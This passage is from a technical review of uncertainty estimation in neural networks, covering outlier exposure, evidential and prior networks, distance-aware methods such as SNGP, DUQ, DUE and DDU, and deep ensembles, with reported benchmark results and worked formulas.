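For image classifiers, the outliers came from a huge set of web pictures, and the test images came from other sources. Average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10, from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.665 to 0.906 for a place classifier. It also rose from 0.616 to 0.893 for a film-review classifier. Outliers from a generative network meant to produce images near the border between classes improved AUROC much less. In that comparison, AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.881 to 0.896 with generated images and to 0.972 with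 real ones.

The training outliers don't need to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network meets later. A house-number classifier trained with outdoor and everyday photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis as unfamiliar. But variety matters. A CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved when its only outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, whereas 50,000 pictures from the varied web collection worked about as well as the full collection.

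### How far the uncertainty spreads

Outlier exposure also tests the spreading hypothesis. Rashid and colleagues multiplied random noise by 10,000 and measured how much of it a classifier accepted as familiar, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the truly familiar images. Networks trained with outlier exposure accepted all of the noise inputs on three of five datasets, 99% on a fourth and 57% on the fifth. In a two-dimensional illustration, confidence fell outside the data, as intended, but rose again farther out. The ReLU theorem predicts this rise, since it holds however the network was trained.

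Adding a "none of these" class, similar to Hafner and colleagues' "unfamiliar" output, gave erratic results. For CIFAR-10, the network accepted an average of 20% of the far-away inputs over five runs, with a margin of 20 percentage points. Four runs that rejected all these inputs and one that accepted them all would produce these figures.

Rashid and colleagues then changed the logit of the extra class to a sum of squared features with positive weights:

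$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

Far from the data, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to distance, while this logit grows in proportion to the square of the distance and eventually becomes the largest. The team proved that this happens in almost every direction for a ReLU network, and the measured acceptance rate was zero on all five datasets.

None of these far-away inputs is a valid image. On realistic unfamiliar images, plain outlier exposure did reduce the acceptance rate for CIFAR-10, from 51% to 12%, and both kinds of extra class reduced it to about 6%. So the uncertainty a network learns in training extends somewhat beyond the examples used to teach it, but it covers all unfamiliar inputs only if the architecture ensures it.

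### Better made-up inputs

Recent work tries to make artificial outliers more realistic. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses an image generator to insert strange objects into ordinary street scenes and trains the detector to find them. This solves the problem of speckle, because everything around the object is a normal street. According to the paper, outlier exposure still works less well when the training outliers don't resemble the anomalies the detector meets later. A car's detector could therefore learn to notice only the kinds of object an image generator tends to draw.

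*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) creates outliers among the network's internal features instead of its pixels. It tries to place them at a middle distance from real data, because the network can't separate outliers that are too close and learns nothing from obvious ones. It targets near-OOD inputs, where noise training did worst. If the features don't already separate normal from abnormal inputs, the synthetic outliers can overlap with normal data.

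Function-space priors are a more general approach. The designer specifies which functions are plausible, for example those of a Gaussian process, whose variance grows away from the data, and training pulls the network towards them. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) explains that the KL divergence between a finite network and a Gaussian process is infinite, because they put their probability on sets of functions that don't overlap. The paper therefore compares them only at a finite set of points, which someone must again choose.

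Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, adjust the network's activation functions until random weights produce functions like the desired ones. A single wide hidden layer was enough to match their targets. This puts the assumption in the network instead of the training inputs, but the designer still has to know which functions to choose.

### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

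Softmax can give the same output, 0.25 for each of four classes, for an ambiguous scan and an unfamiliar one. Some methods try to distinguish these cases by predicting a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. The predicted probability of each class is $\alpha_k / S$, where $S$ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger $S$ means a narrower distribution. The parameters (25, 25, 25, 25) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both predict 0.25 for each class, but the first set concentrates the distribution near those probabilities, while the second makes every set of probabilities equally plausible.

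Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, are trained to output a narrow distribution around the correct class for training inputs and a flat distribution, (1, 1, 1, 1), for a set of outliers. As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, the networks' success depends on how well those outliers represent the unfamiliar inputs that appear in use, so they share the main weakness of outlier exposure.

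Evidential networks are usually trained without outliers. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, and $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. With evidence of 16 for urgent referral and none for the other three options, $S$ is 20 and the probability of urgent referral is 17/20, or 0.85. The reported uncertainty is $K/S$, which is 0.2 here and would be 1 with no evidence. A regulariser, an extra term in the loss, pulls the distribution towards (1, 1, 1, 1). But the loss is computed only on training inputs, so the evidence can take any value elsewhere.

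Posterior networks address that gap by computing the evidence from a density. They set $\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k)$, where $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$ and $p(z \mid k)$ is the estimated density of that class at the input's internal features $z$. Evidence is then low for unfamiliar inputs, provided that the network gives them features that are rare in the training data.

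### What a coin reveals about these losses

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that such networks cannot learn epistemic uncertainty by minimising their usual losses on the training data. The basic difficulty is that the data contain outcomes, such as heads or tails, but not a correct level of ignorance to compare the network's uncertainty with.

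Suppose a learner must give a distribution $Q$ over a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$. For a toss $y$ (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the average squared loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[(\theta - y)^2\bigr] = (\bar{\theta} - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta)$$

where $\bar{\theta}$ is the mean of $Q$. Any spread in $Q$ adds to the loss. If half the tosses are heads, complete certainty that $\theta = 0.5$ costs 0.25 per toss and a uniform $Q$ costs 0.33. Those numbers are the same after 10 tosses and after 10,000, so the learner does best by being certain from the start. The same holds for any convex loss, including the logarithmic loss of ordinary classifiers.

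Evidential and posterior networks avoid this collapse with their regulariser, which charges $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between $Q$ and the uniform distribution. For the logarithmic loss, the best $Q$ has a simple form, a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + \hat{p}/\lambda$ and $1 + (1-\hat{p})/\lambda$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of heads. The number of tosses doesn't appear in it. For a coin with half heads, the standard deviation of $Q$ is:

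| Tosses | Bayesian posterior, uniform prior | Regularised loss, $\lambda = 1$ | Regularised loss, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.139 |

The regulariser adds its penalty once per toss, whereas Bayesian inference applies one prior to the whole dataset. Setting $\lambda = 1/N$ after $N$ tosses would fix this in the coin example. Bengs and colleagues also consider shrinking $\lambda$, but object that the designer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. The fix is also harder to apply to a network, because $N$ would have to be the number of examples relevant to a particular input, which is roughly what the uncertainty was supposed to indicate.

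The theorems are stronger evidence than the accompanying simulation. With $\lambda = 1$, the simulated spread shrank steadily between 10 and 100,000 tosses, but these results match a calculation that applies the penalty once for the whole sample, so they don't test the case in the table. The theorems cover only the losses in use at the time, and Bengs and colleagues don't rule out a better one.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) extended the argument in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showing that the losses of prior, posterior and several evidential networks are versions of one objective, whose ideal solution doesn't depend on the sample size. In their view, these networks are really detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and do well on some tests despite estimating uncertainty poorly. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential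 Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) raises similar doubts.

Defenders have largely accepted the point. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive evidential networks from a generalised form of Bayesian updating, but agree that the networks' uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data. They call this uncertainty "distributional" to distinguish it from uncertainty about the model. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses the method as a heuristic and relies on regularisation and early stopping to prevent collapse. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the usual loss with one derived from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for describing ignorance.

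The coin argument also applies in part to noise contrastive priors. Their penalty covers inputs outside the data, so it can train the network to be unsure there, but the designer chooses how unsure. Where there is data, the loss averages the fit over real inputs and the penalty over noised ones, so adding data doesn't change the balance between them. The resulting uncertainty is better suited to flagging unfamiliar inputs than to measuring how much the network has left to learn.

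Shen and colleagues recommend bringing back uncertainty about the model itself. They train several networks on resampled data and teach a single network to imitate the spread of their predictions, which takes more computation. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) proposes a related method that puts one prior on the unknown distribution of the data. After $N$ examples, a share $\alpha/(\alpha + N)$ of the expected distribution still comes from a base distribution that the designer picked in advance, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior. With $\alpha = 10$, that share is half after 10 examples and 0.1% after 10,000. With this method, the influence of the made-up data shrinks as real data arrive, but the designer still has to choose the made-up data.

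## Can distance from the training data be built into the network?

Training on made-up inputs works only as well as the designer's guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Distance-aware networks don't need that guess because they are designed to become more uncertain as an input moves away from the training data in any direction. Gaussian processes do this automatically, so most designs attach one to a neural network or imitate one.

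### The variance of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the RBF kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. Given $N$ training inputs, the variance of the function at a new input $x$ is

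$$\mathrm{var}(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K + \tau I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_x$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_x$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each training input, $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and the ridge $\tau$ allows for noise in the outcomes.

With a single training point, $\ell = 1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}/1.01$. This is about 0.01 at the point itself, 0.64 at distance 1 and almost exactly 1 at distance 3, where the variance is back to its value before any data. The outcomes don't appear in the formula, so in regression the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie.

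Gaussian processes are hard to use on photographs for two reasons. Inverting $K$ takes time proportional to $N^3$, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what matters. In a 32 by 32 colour photograph with values between 0 and 1, adding 0.1 to every value brightens the picture slightly and moves it about 5.5 units, as far as the random noise in the earlier example. Darkening a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which changes 27 values by 0.5, moves it only 2.6 units. A Gaussian process trained on the original would be more uncertain about the brighter copy than about the one with the dark spot, whatever the length-scale, even though the spot could be the haemorrhage a doctor is looking for.

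Most methods therefore measure distance between features, $h(x)$, which are the values in the network's last hidden layer.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse happens because a network trained to classify can discard information that doesn't help it separate the training classes. The network can then map unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features as training inputs, so the Gaussian process assigns them low variance.

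*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both usually lie within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$ and treats (1, 1000) as an ordinary input. Ignoring $x_2$ is a problem if it is a medical measurement but correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet, and the training data can't show which case applies.

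Training the network and the Gaussian process together can make collapse worse, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. The usual loss includes a complexity penalty, $\log |K + \sigma^2 I|$. For two training inputs and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the determinant is $1.01^2 - k^2$, where $k$ is the kernel value between their features. The penalty is about 0.01 at $k = 0.1$ and −3.2 at $k = 0.99$, so training can lower the loss by moving the features closer together.

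The same team trained two models of this kind on CIFAR-10 photographs and used the models' uncertainty to pick out images of house numbers. Without limits on how much the network could distort distances, one model had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. With the limits, its AUROC rose to 0.959, and the other model's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The versions with limits also had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limits.

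### Keeping distances within limits

The safeguard is a two-sided bound, called a bi-Lipschitz condition:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower limit $L_1$ prevents collapse, and the upper limit $L_2$ stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

Networks with residual blocks can satisfy both limits. Each block adds its result to its input, $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$. If the difference between $g_l(x)$ and $g_l(x')$ is never more than $\alpha$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 12 blocks, the limits for the whole network are $0.5^{12} \approx 0.0002$ and $1.5^{12} \approx 130$. Distinct inputs therefore keep distinct features, but the network can still distort distances greatly.

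Spectral normalization keeps $\alpha$ small by capping the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Power iteration estimates that norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. If the estimate $\hat\lambda$ exceeds the cap $c$, the training procedure replaces the matrix $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$.

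The lower limit is positive only if $\alpha$ is below 1. At $\alpha = 1$, a block could compute $g_l(x) = -x$ and map every input to zero. The caps used in practice are much looser. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 3 in 2021, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, and Hofman and colleagues use 6 in their 2026 software. Common architectures also break the conditions by shrinking an image on its way to the features, which loses information, and by using batch normalization, which stretched differences about 12-fold in some layers of trained networks.

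According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), strictly preserving distances is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since a very tight cap pushes each block towards passing its input on unchanged. Spectral normalization therefore encourages a network to preserve distances but doesn't guarantee that it will.

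Other designs control both limits more directly. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the limits into the architecture. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a penalty whenever a layer's smallest stretch falls below the lower limit or its largest exceeds the upper one. *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (2025) sets limits of 0.75 and 1.25 for data from fusion research, then rescales the resulting variances to make them reliable on familiar data.

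### The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. It applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which works as follows:

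1. The layer turns the features into $D$ cosine values, called random Fourier features: $\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(W h(x) + b)$. The entries of $W$ and $b$ are random numbers that training never changes. For large $D$, the product $\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$ is close to the RBF kernel between the two inputs' features. Liu and colleagues use $D = 1{,}024$, so the matrix to invert is 1,024 by 1,024 however many training examples there are.
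2. The logit for class $k$ is $\phi(x)^\top \beta_k$. Gradient descent trains the output weights $\beta_k$ and the hidden layers together, as in an ordinary network.
3. In the last pass through the training data, the procedure adds up a precision matrix for each class, $\hat\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i \hat p_{ik}(1 - \hat p_{ik})\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$, where $\hat p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $i$. This is a Laplace approximation: it describes the uncertainty about $\beta_k$ with a Normal distribution centred on the trained weights, which is narrower in directions that many training examples cover.
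4. For a new input, the variance of the logit is $v_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \hat\Sigma_k\, \phi(x)$. The network divides each logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v_k(x)/8}$ before applying softmax, so a larger variance lowers the confidence.

The division in the last step has a modest effect by itself. For the logits 4, 1, 0 and 0, a variance of 1, which is about the maximum in this basic version, lowers confidence from 0.92 to 0.87. Most of the fall in confidence has to come from the logits themselves, which in a Gaussian process return to zero far from the data. The 2022 version also has an amplitude setting that can increase the variance, and its designers recommend fitting this setting on held-out familiar data.

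The formula in step 4 approximates an average over possible logits. The alternative is to sample logits and average the softmax outputs, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) replaces softmax's exponential with the cumulative Normal distribution $\Phi$. For a logit with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $\Phi$ is exactly $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, so only the final division by the sum over classes remains approximate. With SNGP and similar methods, this gave better uncertainty estimates than sampling with softmax.

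With random features, the variance eventually shrinks even where there are no data, because the output layer has a fixed number of weights per class and enough training examples will determine them all. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the middle of the data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 examples, but with a million it was as narrow as it was where there were data. Liu and colleagues later tried a similar problem and found that random features closely followed an exact Gaussian process, apart from some ripples. The rival approximation, which van Amersfoort and colleagues prefer, did not return to its starting assumptions in the gap. Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't claim that their approximation is better in general.

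### The worst-case argument for distance

Liu and colleagues justify their design with a game against nature. The model predicts class probabilities for an input unlike the training data, and nature then picks the true class that makes the prediction look worst. With four classes and the logarithmic loss, an even prediction costs $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ whatever the truth is. The confident prediction above, 0.92 for one class, costs only 0.08 if it is right but 4.1 if the true class is one of the two least likely. Any departure from an even prediction raises the worst-case loss. The best strategy over all inputs is therefore

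$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the kind of input seen in training and $p_{\text{train}}$ is what the model learned there.

This assumes that nothing is known about the unfamiliar region, that nature is adversarial and that all the classes are equally distinct. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on trucks but not pickup trucks. Given a pickup truck, it should probably answer "truck", because assigning equal probability to every class would discard useful knowledge.

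The argument shows that a model needs a good estimate of $q(x)$. It doesn't show that distance is the only way to get one, although the paper calls distance awareness a necessary condition. The paper's definition of that condition is also slightly wrong. It requires uncertainty to rise with the average distance to the training data, which a Gaussian process doesn't satisfy. If the training data lie at −5 and 5, the average distance is 5 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 5$, but the variance is close to 1 at $x = 0$ and close to 0 at $x = 5$.

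### DUQ, DUE and DDU

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, has no Gaussian process. It keeps a centre $e_c$ for each class, a running average of that class's features, and scores an input by

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of $e_c$, $W_c$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a length-scale. The class with the highest score is the answer, and a low top score signals an unfamiliar input. To prevent collapse, DUQ adds the penalty $\lambda\,\bigl(\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \rVert^2 - 1\bigr)^2$, which discourages both too little and too much sensitivity to the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain why this works. The gradient of a single number points in one direction, and the penalty has no effect on the thousands of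 directions at right angles to it, so features could still collapse.

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), a 2021 method, combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process based on inducing points, a small set of learned points that stand in for the full training set. Inducing points avoid the shrinking variance of random features, and ten were enough for CIFAR-10.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a simpler method, DDU, which keeps the ordinary softmax layer. DDU trains the network with spectral normalization, then fits one Normal distribution per class to the features of the training data. A low density at a new input's features indicates epistemic uncertainty. Where the density is high, the spread of the softmax probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty.

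| Method | How it measures distance | Protection against collapse | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Gaussian process on random features | Residual blocks, spectral normalization | About 60% more time per prediction |
| DUQ | Distance to the nearest class centre | Gradient penalty | Five times the training time, 25% more per prediction |
| DUE | Gaussian process on inducing points | Residual blocks, spectral normalization (including batch normalization layers) | About 4% more training time |
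| DDU | Density of the features, one Normal distribution per class | Residual blocks, spectral normalization | Fitting the distributions after training |

The figures for computing requirements come from tests on different networks and hardware, so they are only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues argue that methods such as DUE and DDU become too computationally demanding with the thousand classes of ImageNet, while SNGP still works.

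### What the first experiments found

In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured how well the classifiers detected unfamiliar images using AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. AUPR is another ranking measure with a perfect score of 1, but its chance level depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images.

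| Method | Accuracy | ECE, familiar photographs | ECE, corrupted photographs | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 96.0% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 ms |
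| DUQ | 94.7% | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.7 ms |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 ms |

Spectral normalization and the Gaussian process layer, the two parts of SNGP, each made calibration on corrupted photographs slightly worse when used alone. Together they nearly matched the ensemble in about a sixth of the time. The combination also worked best in a language model that sorted requests to a chat assistant into 150 types. AUROC for spotting requests outside those types was 0.897 for the ordinary model, 0.922 with spectral normalization, 0.941 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.969 with both.

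Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a smaller benefit from SNGP in their 2021 comparison. AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.932 for an ordinary network and 0.940 for SNGP, a difference within the margin of error. DUE reached 0.958 and an ensemble of five networks reached 0.967. The two teams computed their uncertainty scores differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues used a score they had found to work better for distance-aware models.

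DUQ's results depended heavily on its penalty. On the same pair of datasets, its AUROC was 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it, which was lower than an ordinary network's 0.906. On a simpler pair of datasets (pictures of clothing and handwritten digits), a weak penalty raised AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and a strong one lowered it to 0.934.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on deciding which cases to pass to an expert. The task was to predict how much a treatment would help each person, using about 750 records from a health programme for infants. When DUE deferred the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty, the typical error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it deferred 10% at random. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14.

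### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

Liu and colleagues define distance awareness using a meaningful distance, such as how much two sentences differ in meaning. But for images, spectral normalization limits how much the network's internal representation can change relative to pixel distance. Slightly brightening a photograph can be a larger change by this measure than adding a dark spot.

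Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) reply in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* that the network can still rearrange its features within the limits, and that training encourages it to make the distances between them meaningful because that improves its predictions. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that residual networks roughly preserve distances in the smooth, large-scale part of an image. That should help more with changes in overall shape than in fine texture.

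If the distance limits were responsible for good uncertainty estimates, tightening them should improve the estimates. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, using handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They found no clear improvement for SNGP, DUQ or DDU, and for DUQ a stronger penalty was associated with worse estimates (a correlation of −0.83). The only clear benefit came in a method that doesn't rely on distance and instead trains the network to reconstruct its input from the features. They suspect that pixel distance is the reason tightening the limits didn't help.

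Postels and colleagues also tested how well each score ranks wrong answers above right ones as images deteriorate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC for this ranking was 0.850 for an ensemble, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.782 for the softmax output of an ordinary network, 0.773 for DUQ and 0.673 for DDU's density. In a driving simulator with changing daylight and rain, DDU's density scored 0.467, slightly worse than chance. They conclude that only SNGP consistently beats ordinary softmax, but the two were level in the simulator (0.853 and 0.854).

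A density measures how common an input's features are, not how likely the answer is to be right. The comparison is a little unfair to DDU, which uses the density only to decide whether to trust softmax and relies on softmax for ambiguous but familiar inputs. Still, choosing cases for review by density alone would have worked no better in that simulator than choosing at random.

Results also depend on whether training succeeds. Postels and colleagues could not get DUQ to train on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and blamed its class centres, which are noisy when each class has few examples. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but attributes it to the gradient penalty, and DUQ worked better once spectral normalization replaced that penalty. Liu and colleagues did train DUQ on CIFAR-100, reaching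 78.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless rate DUQ, DUE and DDU as comparable to ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The main evidence they cite is the paper that introduced DDU, so their rating is not an independent check.

A variant in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) adds distance awareness to an already trained network. It stores the values that the training data produce just before an activation function, then replaces that function with a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's mean equals the original function's output, so the network's predictions don't change. Its variance grows as a new input's values move away from the stored ones. The method is still vulnerable to feature collapse in the earlier layers.

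### One set of features, one explanation

Suppose a network has learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones by brightness, as in the parable. The network can then give a sunlit American tank features very close to those of the sunlit Soviet tanks in the training set, so a distance-aware output layer reports little uncertainty. The layer accounts for many ways of turning those features into an answer, but treats the features as fixed. A second network might have learned to use the tanks' shape instead, and its disagreement with the first would show that the training data fit both rules.

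Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a limitation of SNGP, DUQ, DUE and DDU. Fortuin and colleagues responded by training an ensemble of SNGP-style networks with an added model of label noise, and found that it outperformed other ensembles. Liu and colleagues also recommend combining several SNGP networks where possible. In their two-dimensional examples, an ensemble of ordinary networks was uncertain mainly near the boundary between classes and stayed confident far from the data, where distance awareness helps most.

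## What does disagreement among several networks show?

Several separately trained networks can show that the training data fit more than one explanation, if they learn different ones. In such a group, called a deep ensemble, the average of the members' predictions is the answer, and their spread is used to measure ignorance.

### Training, averaging and measuring the spread

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, describe the standard procedure:

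1. Take several networks of the same design, usually five, and give each one different random starting weights.
2. Train each network separately on the whole dataset, in its own random order. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities get the best expected score. The usual logarithmic loss qualifies.
3. For a new input, run all the networks and average their predicted probabilities.

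An older way to make the networks differ is to train each on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in these experiments resampling made the results worse. Different starting weights and a different order of examples were enough to make the networks differ.

In regression, each of the $M$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. The variance of the combined prediction, whose mean is $\mu_*$, splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts as before:

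$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bigl(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two networks predict means of 10 and 14, each with a noise variance of 1, their combined variance is 5, of which 1 comes from noise and 4 from disagreement. If both networks instead predict a mean of 12 with a noise variance of 5, the combined variance is still 5, but all of it comes from noise.

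For classification, the usual split is based on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even one:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction. The disagreement term $I$ is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer from knowing which network to use. Two pairs of networks with the same average prediction can differ greatly in this term:

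| Predictions of the two networks | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of each network | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The two networks in the first pair have learned conflicting rules, and more data could show which is right. In the second pair, both networks assign equal probability to the two outcomes.

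Averaging the networks' predictions also makes them more accurate. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the gain came from the first few. When they trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, the average prediction became less certain as the ensemble grew. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so an unfamiliar input can produce little disagreement if it resembles a familiar one.

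### Why different starts lead to different networks

The training loss of a large network has many separate low regions, or basins, and the starting weights largely determine which one training reaches. Distance between weights is a poor measure of how different two solutions are because, for example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) therefore also compared the networks' predictions in *Deep Ensembles*.

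Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts reached similar accuracy but made different mistakes, while networks saved at different points of one training run gave similar predictions. On pictures of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, a disagreement score closely related to mutual information was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for networks from a single run, and 0.034 for networks made by randomly varying each weight around one solution. The random start contributed more to the differences between independent runs than the order of the training examples.

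### Nothing forces the networks to disagree

These measurements don't guarantee that networks will disagree wherever they lack data. The loss depends only on the training data, so nothing in it rewards disagreement outside it. If brightness is much easier to learn than the shape of a tank, all five networks may learn brightness, and they will then confidently call a sunlit American tank Soviet.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. If the agent has never received a reward, every network in its ensemble can fit this experience by predicting zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. The ensemble then reports no uncertainty about those places, and the agent has no reason to explore them.

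D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) point out in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that adding networks to an ensemble may bring no further improvement, because separately trained networks can collapse to the same function.

### Building disagreement in

Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network $p_k$, called a prior function, to each member of the ensemble. Each member outputs the sum $f_k(x) + p_k(x)$, and training adjusts only $f_k$ to fit the data. If the agent has seen zero reward in some place, each $f_k$ learns to cancel its own $p_k$ there, and the members agree. In an unvisited place, the prior functions of two members might output 2 and −1, so the members disagree by about 3 as long as their trained parts stay near zero there. But what $f_k$ learns in visited places can also make it cancel $p_k$ in unvisited ones, which reduces the disagreement. For linear models with Gaussian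 noise, the method gives exactly the correct Bayesian uncertainty if each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the outcomes.

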